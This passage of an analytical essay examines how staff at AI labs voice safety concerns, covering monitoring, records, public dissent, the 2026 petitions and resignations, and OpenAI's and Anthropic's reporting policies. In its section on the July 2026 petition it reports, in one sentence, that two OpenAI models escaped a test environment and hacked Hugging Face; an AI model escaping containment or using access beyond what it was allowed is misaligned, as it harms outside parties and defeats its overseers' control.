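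Bernstein placed three Chinese-born undergraduates on the production lines as ordinary workers. Only three senior managers knew who they were. The students lived in the factory's dormitories and dictated their observations during breaks, gathering about 800 hours of material within eleven working days. They found that workers put effort into hiding what they were doing from anyone who watched, using codes and other tricks. Much of what the workers hid was useful, such as small experiments and departures from the official method that improved the work.

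Bernstein then ran a five-month field experiment in which curtains gave some production lines a little privacy. Workers behind a curtain could still see one another. He reports that the curtains improved the lines' performance significantly and that the gains lasted. Managers could still count the phones each line produced, so in Prat's terms they could no longer observe the action but could still observe the consequence.

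The experiment measured output and did not test whether workers raised warnings. Workers who hide a faster way to assemble phones still produce more of them, but hiding a falling test score has no such benefit. Privacy could even do harm, since an unobserved team can skip a safety check as easily as it can try out an improvement. The finding that people who are visible all day put effort into looking normal probably does apply to labs. Bernstein cites an older case in which managers with orders to make surprise inspections telephoned ahead to give the time and route. A lab that audits its safety tests could have the same problem.

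The curtain also suggests a compromise. A team could discuss an odd result privately for two days before its notes open to the whole company. The researcher could then ask a naive question in front of six people instead of two thousand, and most of the three weeks before the release would still be left.

Giving employees information is different from watching them. *Effects of Transparent Performance Data on Employee Performance* (Li and Bernstein, 2022) reports a field experiment at a service organisation that began showing employees their work group's daily performance figures, which only supervisors had seen before. Strictly nonproductive time fell by 11 percent relative to a control group, and the improvement was larger among employees who had thought their supervisors unsupportive. The experiment concerns productivity rather than dissent, but it is a reason not to assume that every kind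 of visibility makes people hide what they are doing.

### Chat archives and leak investigations

Much of the conversation inside AI labs is written. For example, Anthropic's employees keep notebook channels on Slack, which let colleagues follow their unfinished thoughts. The channels also create a record similar to the Fed's transcripts, except that nobody has to type it up and a reader can search it by name within seconds. People tend to write chat messages as casually as they speak, even though the messages last as long as a formal memo.

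Leaks give a company a reason to search staff records. More than 2,000 employees had received Dario Amodei's memo when somebody passed it to a news site in March 2026. An investigator with that many suspects would naturally check the records of who opened the file, who copied it and who had been complaining. OpenAI's rules on who may discuss a project also create evidence, because a message about the project from someone without clearance is suspicious in itself.

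Artificial intelligence makes such searches much cheaper. Human reviewers can read only a small part of a big company's staff email. A language model could read all of it and rank employees by how likely they seem to leak.

Software that monitors staff for leaks would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, five of whom leak something in a year. If the software flags four of them and 2 percent of everyone else, 40 of the 44 people flagged will have leaked nothing. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever leakers are rare.

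The 40 wouldn't be a random selection, either. Like a potential leaker, a conscientious researcher trying to find out whether the 71 is real opens other teams' files, saves copies of worrying results, asks colleagues what they know and writes bitter messages about management. If she thinks her inquiries could draw her into a leak investigation, she might raise her estimate of the chance of damage to her career from 0.2 to 0.3. The value of speaking up then falls from 5 in the original example to 20 − 18 − 3 = −1, so she keeps quiet, although the company never meant to discourage her.

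This can happen even if she doesn't know the software exists. If a lab won't say what it monitors, its employees have to guess how much it does, and the anxious ones will overestimate it. They may remember the engineers Google fired over access to documents.

A lab has secrets worth protecting, but it can protect them with narrower monitoring. It could watch for unusual copying of model weights or bulk downloads of code, which a researcher worried about safety has little need to do, without tracking employees' opinions about management. It could require a named person outside an employee's management to approve any search of her messages, and keep a log of the searches. It could also forbid investigators from telling her manager about any safety concerns they find.

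A more helpful use of the same software would be to list every safety question that has gone unanswered in the internal channels for three days and send the list to the head of safety. This might catch a warning that two thousand people had each left for someone else to answer. It would work only as long as employees trusted it, since they could easily discuss their doubts at lunch instead.

### How a record can protect a dissenter

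Executives can have their own reasons to dislike records, and those running Google's Dragonfly project often avoided written notes. The privacy reviewers' written report made it much harder to claim later that nobody had warned the company.

A record can show what the researcher said, when she said it and who heard it. If the lab removes her from the project a month later, she will probably have to prove that the people who removed her knew about her warning, and a dated message is better evidence than her memory. Having a record should therefore lower her perceived penalty. It could also raise perceived effect, because a manager who knows an inquiry could find the message in his inbox has a reason to order the rerun. If the chance of a penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the chance of a delay rises from 0.2 to 0.3, speaking up is worth 30 − 6 − 3 = 21 instead of 5.

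Some managers will make sure they never receive the message. They may ask her to phone instead, or tell her to come back when she has more evidence. After seeing their counterparts' emails in court, they may well think this is only prudent.

The company also owns the record. It can restrict who sees a recording, delete it on schedule or close the researcher's account on the day it dismisses her. If she takes a copy home, she may be breaking the company's rules or even the law. A record can protect her only if somebody who doesn't report to her manager holds a copy and she has a right to obtain it in a dispute.

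It matters who decides to make the record. When the researcher chooses to write down her concern, she can wait until she has checked the settings and can say clearly what she knows. A compulsory recording also captures the earlier conversation, in which she may have been confused, rude or wrong, and anyone who wants to discredit her can quote from it.

A lab could leave exploratory discussions off the record and keep a short, dated note of each concern, the evidence for it and the reply. Before 1993, Fed members thought they had a similar arrangement, with free discussion in the room and written minutes afterwards. A manager could still use an unrecorded conversation to talk a researcher out of writing anything down, so researchers should be able to file a note without their manager's agreement.

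## Disagreeing in front of colleagues

In a dated note, the researcher tells the recipient what she thinks. If she brings up the 71 at the release meeting instead, the whole team hears it, and she finds out from their reactions whether anyone agrees. A colleague may have had the same worry for a week, and open criticism can make it easier for the group to object. But it can also be riskier for the person who goes first, because her manager has to answer her in front of people he has promised a release date, and he may hold it against her.

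### How private doubts become public

Everyone on a release team can doubt that a model is ready while taking the others' silence for confidence. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Objecting aloud can end it by making the doubt common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on a single person. In his model, each member of a group joins in once enough others have. Suppose one member of the release team will object whatever the others do, another will object once one person has, another once two people have, and so on up to somebody who needs to see nine. One objection leads to the next until all ten have objected. If the member who needed one companion is replaced by someone who needs two, the boldest person objects,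 nobody follows, and the manager hears one objection instead of ten. The two teams are almost equally worried, but the manager would probably conclude that the whole first team is opposed and that the second has one unreasonable member.

Whether colleagues make the researcher more or less likely to object depends on what she learns about them. If she hears only that nine others have seen the 71, she can leave the objection to them, as the bystander effect predicts. If she hears that four of them have objected, both of the guesses her decision depends on can become more favourable, because she is less likely to be labelled a troublemaker for joining in and the manager will find five people harder to ignore than four.

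A chain of objections can also be mistaken. Some of the ten may object only because respected colleagues did, and if somebody just changed the monitor's setting, all ten are wrong. A team could reduce this risk by having everyone write down, before any discussion, how likely they think it is that the drop is real, and then showing all the answers at once. That way, nobody would have to go first or be able to copy a colleague's answer.

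### What the manager hears

Many employees think it is wrong to challenge a boss in public, whatever their particular boss is like. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson began with interviews at a large company and went on to develop a questionnaire about unspoken rules for speaking up. They identified five beliefs:

- The boss will take criticism of a process or plan personally, having helped to create it.
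- An employee should have solid data or a solution before speaking.
- An employee shouldn't go over the boss's head.
- An employee shouldn't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages careers.

These beliefs helped predict silence even after Detert and Edmondson allowed for other influences. A researcher who questions her manager's release date at a meeting, in front of his boss and with only one test result to show, could break all of the first four rules in one sentence. She may have learned these rules at school or in an earlier job, so announcing a culture of open criticism won't necessarily change her beliefs, and she may stay silent even if her manager would sincerely welcome the objection.

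The rule against embarrassing the boss may even be good advice. In *Keeping It Between Us* (2021), Sofya Isaakyan and colleagues found that managers were less likely to endorse suggestions employees made in front of others than those made in private. They attribute this to managers becoming defensive when an audience makes a suggestion feel like a threat to their image. So if her manager can decide on a rerun himself, the researcher may have a better chance of getting one by talking to him alone.

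But a manager who agrees in private that the number looks bad can promise to look into it and then do nothing. In front of six people he has witnesses, one of whom may know about the changed setting. A private conversation also doesn't show the researcher's colleagues that they aren't the only ones with doubts. And if the manager has staked his reputation on the date, even a tactful private warning may fail, and then she needs to raise the problem in front of others.

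She could tell him privately the day before the meeting, then make sure it comes up there. The warning gives him time to open the meeting by announcing the drop and the rerun himself, which makes him look careful. If he would rather not mention the drop, she can still raise it. This works only if he can't keep her off the agenda. With just a day's notice, he also can't easily stall through the three weeks before the release.

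### The engineer who stayed silent

The space shuttle *Columbia* disaster is a well-known case of someone speaking up informally and then falling silent at the meeting that mattered. During the launch on 16 January 2003, insulating foam struck the shuttle's left wing. NASA engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it.

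Eight days after the launch, the flight's managers were told at a meeting that the foam posed no danger to the shuttle. Rocha was in the room and did not object. He later told ABC News that he was too low in the organisation to speak up to the person leading the meeting. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. The accident investigation board criticised NASA for making its engineers prove that the shuttle was unsafe instead of requiring proof that it was safe.

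Photographs might not have saved the crew, since any rescue would have been difficult. But the meeting was open to Rocha, and he had a specific concern, relevant expertise and at least one colleague who knew what he thought. He seems to have lacked any sign that a warning from someone of his rank would be welcome there. If the person leading an AI lab's release meeting asks only whether there are any objections, a junior researcher can easily say nothing, but a direct question about what the monitor caught is harder to avoid.

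### A petition that executives signed

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement warning that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

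The petition shows that concern was widespread, but it is little evidence of whether staff can safely defy their bosses. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). An employee who signs a statement alongside her chief executive takes little risk, and in Granovetter's terms, the executives' names would have met many people's thresholds for signing all at once.

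The wording was also mild enough to hide disagreement, since someone who wanted her employer to stop training tomorrow could have signed alongside someone who only wanted the government to fund research. The signers didn't ask any company to slow down immediately, and Peter Wildeford, an AI policy expert who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. But 76 people added personal comments, and some went well beyond the joint text. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race towards self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

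An earlier letter in 2026 was a harder test. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had refused. The signers were objecting to something their managers might be about to do, which is closer to the researcher's position at the release meeting.

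### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September, six weeks after the petition, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

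Jacob Coxon apparently said nothing publicly that would surprise his colleagues at Anthropic. In an internal group chat seen by the *New York Times*, one employee wrote that they had all been saying the same thing, and the only difference was that it was now public. Another thought it was good that Coxon had taken the discussion outside the company. These messages come from Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026), a second-hand account of the newspaper's report. Two messages can't show what most of the company thought, but they suggest that at least some staff had been discussing the danger frankly for a while.

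Colleagues then agreed with him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said he was writing in a personal capacity and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

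According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, joined Marks in calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Benton was apparently the employee whose departure the conservative site RedState reported on 12 September in *Second Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Quits* (Becker, 2026).

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, including repeat views by the same people. paddo credits the replies from serving staff for this reach, and points out that earlier resignation posts with similar warnings had at most 6 million views. The replies surely made the warning more credible. But the post had passed 100 million views overnight, and the *Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the post went up, so publicity also played some part.

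In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of third-party evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as paddo recounts. They disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

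### Fear or futility?

On one view, Coxon's resignation shows that open debate failed at Anthropic. He left even though the company had notebook channels, a chief executive who answered staff questions, and colleagues who shared his worry.

If it did fail, fear of punishment was probably not the main reason. Coxon doesn't seem to have accused Anthropic of threatening or silencing him. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any vested, so he was willing to bear a large financial cost. And when he asked lab researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'", he was describing people who think objecting is useless.

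Coxon's objection was also harder for any manager to settle, because he objected to the race itself. If the researcher is right about the 71, Anthropic or any other lab can rerun the test, fix the monitor and delay the release. But the petition's signers, including Amodei, maintained that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. An employee can be completely free to call the race reckless, and have a sympathetic audience, and still reasonably expect nothing to change.

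Coxon even objected to where the debate was happening. paddo quotes his view that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". A better discussion on Slack would not satisfy someone who thinks the public should make the decision.

The evidence that staff aren't afraid to disagree openly has gaps, however. Hubinger and Marks both lead teams, and the record leaves out anyone who was too frightened to post. Egypt Independent reported that about a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google described colleagues organising through encrypted chats and private dinners as well as internal channels. Some were urging executives to pause development. The dinners may have been private for convenience, but people usually encrypt chats to keep others from reading them.

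Coxon's case is also a poor test of Anthropic's internal channels because he had so little time to use them. He told Axios he had been there for four months, and paddo cites a report that he joined only in July. He may have brought much of his pessimism from OpenAI. Stronger evidence would be someone resigning after raising a specific problem at Anthropic for two years and receiving no answer.

Open debate may have affected how he left more than whether he left. He could confidently make his most striking claim, that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, because colleagues had told him what they thought. In a company where nobody discussed such things, he might have assumed that he was unusually anxious and kept quiet. Executives might have preferred that, but outsiders would have learned less about what staff believed.

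The company's response creates an incentive to resign publicly. Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation. It may have had little to do with Coxon, since Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and a long essay with a three-part plan takes time to write. But employees who had been saying the same things internally for months could easily conclude that a viral resignation got an answer within a week. If they believe that, resigning publicly will seem more effective relative to sending another Slack message. A lab could correct this impression by telling staff which decisions it had made before the resignation and whose objections had influenced them.

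### What staff say they changed at OpenAI

Some evidence also suggests that open disagreement works. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill on transparency and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

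OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson told Curi that the company has a lot of internal debate and considers this good, but that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast capabilities are advancing. Both accounts could be partly true, because researchers see those capabilities first and explain them to executives.

Each side has a reason to prefer its version. Staff who argued for a bill would like to think they made the difference, while a company negotiating with Washington doesn't want to look as if its employees control it. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Executives had other reasons to change course. Sources close to the companies said political backlash had made some regulation look inevitable,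 so companies preferred to shape the rules.

Evidence that OpenAI changed its position on the bills its staff cared about, but not on similar bills they ignored, would help separate these causes. The donation is slightly better evidence than the legislation because researchers had criticised that specific group. Still, general political pressure could explain both the criticism and Brockman's decision.

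Much of this argument also took place on X, where researchers post freely about their employers. Public criticism may therefore have produced the changes, rather than radical transparency inside OpenAI, which restricts sensitive projects to cleared staff. Withdrawing a donation or supporting a bill is a smaller sacrifice for a lab than delaying a model. None of these examples shows what happens to people who object to a release date, which is what the researcher wants to know.

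### Concerns that outsiders never see

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some employees wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several people at frontier labs thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

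OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work.

Judging by the report, employees at both labs were arguing about whether to release or even train models, so their safety dissent extended to the most important decisions a lab makes. Yet some people familiar with those arguments also took them to a journalist, ten weeks after Anthropic's chief executive had publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. They may still have doubted that executives were listening, or they may have wanted outside pressure to help their side of an unsettled debate.

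The models in question were also still unreleased, as they would be if an objection had stopped their release. But a lab might hold a model back because it costs too much to run or isn't finished, and a reader of the report can't tell which reason applied.

Outsiders usually hear about a concern when it leads to a resignation or leak, but rarely when a manager accepts it and orders a rerun. Suppose the staff at each of two labs have 200 serious concerns in a year. At the more open lab, staff raise 180 of them, managers settle 176, and four end in resignations or leaks. At the quieter lab, staff raise 20, managers settle 18, and two become public. The open lab would get twice as many news stories, even though its staff withheld only 20 concerns and the quieter lab's staff withheld 180.

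Public departures, or the lack of them, are therefore weak evidence of how well a lab handles dissent. Third-party evaluators with access like an employee's could get better evidence by sampling internal warnings, including those that never reached a newspaper, and checking what managers did about each one. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

### Who can afford to speak

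The employees whose dissent became visible in 2026 had unusual bargaining power. Labs can't build better models without a small number of specialised researchers, and competition for the most sought-after has pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi. They also have favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to post their opinions. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

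Amodei describes using the same pressure on rivals. When candidates accept an offer because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an incentive to believe his own strategy works, but it is plausible that a lab would listen when it loses people it badly wants to hire.

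A researcher with three outside offers can treat a damaged relationship with one manager as a nuisance. Other staff have more to lose. A contractor who checks the monitor's results may not get another contract, and an employee whose visa depends on the company may have to leave the country. Even well-paid researchers differ in how much they risk. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but still had equity in OpenAI, and earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked long enough for their shares to vest, Axios suggests.

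Even top employees have limited bargaining power. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. But the gap between star researchers and everyone else still affects which concerns a lab hears. The stars can speak about regulation, the AI race and the end of the world, while the person who knows that somebody changed the monitor's setting may be a contractor who has never spoken at a release meeting. A prominent researcher could raise the matter for him at little risk to herself, but he would first need a safe way to tell her.

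## Confidential and anonymous reporting channels

A contractor who knows that somebody changed a monitor's setting might want to tell the lab without his team finding out. Many companies have a private channel for this, such as a phone line or web form. Somebody receives his report, decides what kind of problem it describes and assigns someone to investigate. Anyone who handles the report may learn his name and can stop the report from going further.

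Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff and contractors can take AI safety concerns to the Compliance team, either directly or through the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that Compliance manages. Compliance then discusses the concern with people who know the subject. It may pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people are already dealing with it.

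OpenAI says this review aims to find out whether "the right decision makers" have enough information, and doesn't consider it a formal investigation. That suits the contractor, who knows something the decision makers don't, better than it suits the researcher. If the release manager has seen the 71 and decided to go ahead, Compliance could close her case without anyone checking whether he was right. The experts Compliance consults may also be the people who ran or approved the test, since few others understand it.

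### Named, confidential and anonymous reports

Hiding the author's name lowers the chance of a penalty, but it can also lower the chance that the report changes anything. In the original example, speaking up under her own name was worth 5 points to the researcher, with a 0.2 chance of delaying the release and a 0.2 chance of damaging her career. Suppose a confidential report, which hides her name from everyone but Compliance, lowers these chances to 0.18 and 0.1. It would then be worth 18 − 6 − 3 = 9 points. If an anonymous report lowers them to 0.12 and 0.05, it is worth 12 − 3 − 3 = 6. With these invented numbers she should choose confidentiality, but anonymity could easily be better if she suspected that Compliance would tell her manager.

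An anonymous report is less likely to work partly because an investigator will have questions, such as whether both tests used the same planted flaws or who else could change the settings. A researcher who has given her name can answer in five minutes. Some anonymous systems, including OpenAI's Integrity Line, let investigators leave questions that the author can answer without giving a name. But the author has to come back and read them, and each answer makes it easier to guess who wrote the report. If an investigator asks the contractor how he knows about the setting, any honest answer may identify him.

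Anonymity can fail even if the software works. Suppose only six people have seen the 71, and one of them, the researcher, spent Tuesday asking about the monitor's settings. On Friday an anonymous report about the 71 reaches Compliance, and her manager hears of it. If he thinks she is five times as likely to have written it as each of the other five, he will see a 50 percent chance that she did. He may treat her as the author, and he may also suspect someone uninvolved. If his suspicion raises her chance of career damage from 0.05 to 0.15, the anonymous report is worth 12 − 9 − 3 = 0, the same as silence.

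Wide access to information therefore helps protect anonymous reporters. If the result had been in the channel with two thousand readers, any of them could have written the report, although a log of who opened the file would narrow the list. Compartmentalisation has the opposite effect. When a lab restricts a sensitive project to a handful of people, its anonymous line is least useful to them, even though only they know about the project's problems.

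Raising a concern openly also makes it harder to report anonymously later. OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns in the normal course of work, because resolving them can take a lot of context. This is reasonable, but if a researcher argues about the 71 in a meeting and gets nowhere, a later anonymous report would be easy to trace to them.

Someone who reports anonymously also gives up some of the protection of a dated, signed note. To show that she was removed from a project in retaliation, she may have to identify herself and prove that she wrote the report.

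### Reporting to NASA

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System hides reporters' names while still allowing follow-up questions. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have used it since 1976 to report mistakes and hazards. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can fine pilots or suspend their licences. NASA can do neither, so a pilot can admit to flying at the wrong altitude without confessing to the agency that could punish her.

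A report to NASA comes with a strip that has the sender's name and contact details. NASA's analysts can call the sender with questions. They then remove anything in the report that identifies the sender and return the strip, stamped with the date, so NASA keeps no record of who sent it.

She also gets limited immunity. Even if the FAA learns about the mistake from another source and finds that she broke a rule, it won't fine her or suspend her licence as long as the mistake was unintentional, she reported it within ten days and the FAA hasn't found her in violation during the previous five years. The stamped strip proves that she reported in time. The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities without removing the reporter's name.

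Removing identities would work less well in an AI lab. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so an unsigned report about a confusing runway sign is still useful and doesn't reveal who wrote it. In the lab, six people would still recognise an unsigned report about the falling monitor score. NASA also looks mainly for recurring hazards and warns others about them, whereas the researcher needs somebody to order a rerun within three weeks.

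Labs may find limited immunity easier to copy. Whoever changed the monitor's setting knows most about what happened and probably has the most to lose by admitting it. A lab could promise not to penalise anyone who reports their own unintentional mistake within ten days, which would give that person a reason to come forward before the release.

An outside body can also help someone who isn't sure whether there is a problem. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in 2024 to support people who raise concerns about AI companies, runs a service called Third Opinion. It lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The researcher could ask how much a monitor's score usually varies between models, though the experts might need confidential details to interpret her own result.

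### More reports and fewer lawsuits

Heavy use of an internal reporting channel may be a good sign. In the largest study of internal reporting, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, they found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer government fines and material lawsuits, involving smaller amounts.

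Reports might reduce lawsuits by letting managers fix problems before anyone sues. But a company with honest managers could also have more reports because staff trust it and fewer lawsuits because it does less wrong. A company might also improve its hotline, accounting and training at the same time, and the hotline could get credit for the effects of the other changes. A rule that required some companies to open a channel but exempted similar ones would give better evidence of cause.

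The result still makes it hard to treat a low number of reports as good news, as does Edmondson's finding that better-led hospital units had more detected drug errors. The result is less informative about AI safety because fines and lawsuits usually follow lawbreaking or an injury. A lab that ignores the 71 could be lucky and have neither.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a scandal over its exit agreements. That policy was three pages long, and the January 2026 version has 13 pages. In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its commitments on managing the risks of increasingly capable models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the first version, which Anthropic updated in February 2026. The *AI Safety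 Index* (2026) scored the update from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria. The index is a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct, and any good-faith worry that its AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, with an unpublished policy for other matters |
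| Who receives a safety report | Compliance | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer (2025 version) |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages |
| Deadlines | For misconduct, a reply within 2 business days and an update within 30 days, but none for safety concerns | Score of 0 for both prompt acknowledgement and feedback within three months |
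| Escalation to the board | Compliance may refer a concern to a board committee | Score of 0 for a separate channel for reports about senior executives |
| Appeal against the outcome | None stated | Score of 0 |
| Retaliation | Forbidden, including subtle forms such as isolating someone | Forbidden, with examples |
| Reports to authorities | Allowed without telling OpenAI | Allowed independently of internal channels |

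The institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous reporting, although OpenAI's policy explicitly offers it. A low score may therefore mean only that the scorers missed a feature or that the company didn't describe it.

The policies differ most in scope. OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include weaknesses in monitoring, so the 71 clearly qualifies. At Anthropic, the researcher would need to suspect a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy or use the unpublished policy. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records that Anthropic told the institute in 2025 that its rules also cover credible safety concerns that violate no specific policy, but outsiders can't read the terms. The February update lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help a researcher who isn't ready to accuse anyone.

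Anthropic also changes what counts as a breach whenever it rewrites its commitments. The company aligned the February update with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse what it called version 3.0's "walk-back on pause commitments". An employee who thought the company should pause because an earlier version required it might find no breach to report under the new version.

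OpenAI accepts a wider range of safety concerns but promises less follow-up on them than on reports of misconduct. Someone who reports fraud should get a reply within two business days, and an investigator will gather documents and interview people. Safety concerns get a less formal review with no deadline, so the model in question could be released before Compliance finishes.

An intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct. Whether the contractor's report leads to an investigation could therefore depend on whether somebody changed the setting deliberately, which may be hard to know without investigating.

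OpenAI also asks staff to use these channels to report media leaks, colleagues who bypass access controls and, unless the law protects it, the removal of documents from company systems. Compliance could receive the researcher's warning about the monitor in the same week that a colleague reports her for downloading files. OpenAI promises that it can't use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify anyone, and restricts other reports to people who need to know. An employee who already fears a leak investigation would have to trust the company to keep the two reports separate.

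Getting a concern to the board is difficult under either policy. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that whistleblowers can report to a board member or committee, but under its published policy, Compliance decides whether a safety concern goes there. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy sent reports to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was then the Responsible Scaling Officer, and sent reports about him to the president. If the researcher thought the company's leaders as a group were too eager to release the model, neither route would take her report to someone clearly independent of them.

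### How much a promise against retaliation is worth

OpenAI's protection covers anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, even if the cause turns out to be just a changed setting. In the model, a promise like this lowers the perceived penalty for false alarms. The company may also contact people 30 to 45 days after certain misconduct investigations to ask whether they have faced retaliation. However, retaliation such as a lost promotion might come a year later, and these follow-ups don't extend to ordinary safety reviews.

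The policy excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Some exclusion is necessary, because otherwise nobody who had filed a report could get a bad review. But a manager can punish someone and call it performance management, and an outsider often won't be able to tell the difference.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that the decision was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She denies the allegation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this itself sends a message to the remaining staff. OpenAI may have been justified, but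 employees who don't know the facts could become more cautious about raising concerns.

Employees may also be unable to enforce the promise. Most US technology workers are employed "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that an internal policy usually gives employees no enforceable rights unless it explicitly grants them and the employment contract doesn't cancel them. OpenAI's policy contains no wording that grants such rights.

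AIWI nevertheless considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier lab had published. It had sent the company 13 recommendations on the 2024 version and found that the new one at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It welcomed the larger role for Compliance because the Legal team, which was heavily involved before, has a duty to protect the company. But it found no right of appeal, no clear guarantee of Compliance's independence and no sign that OpenAI measures how well the system works. AIWI assessed only the written policy, so OpenAI may do some of these things in practice.

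### Whether staff know and trust the channels

AIWI also interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies. It found that a large share didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system. In its anonymous survey, one person said they weren't well informed about the procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider claimed that managers would automatically learn if someone took training on the whistleblowing process.

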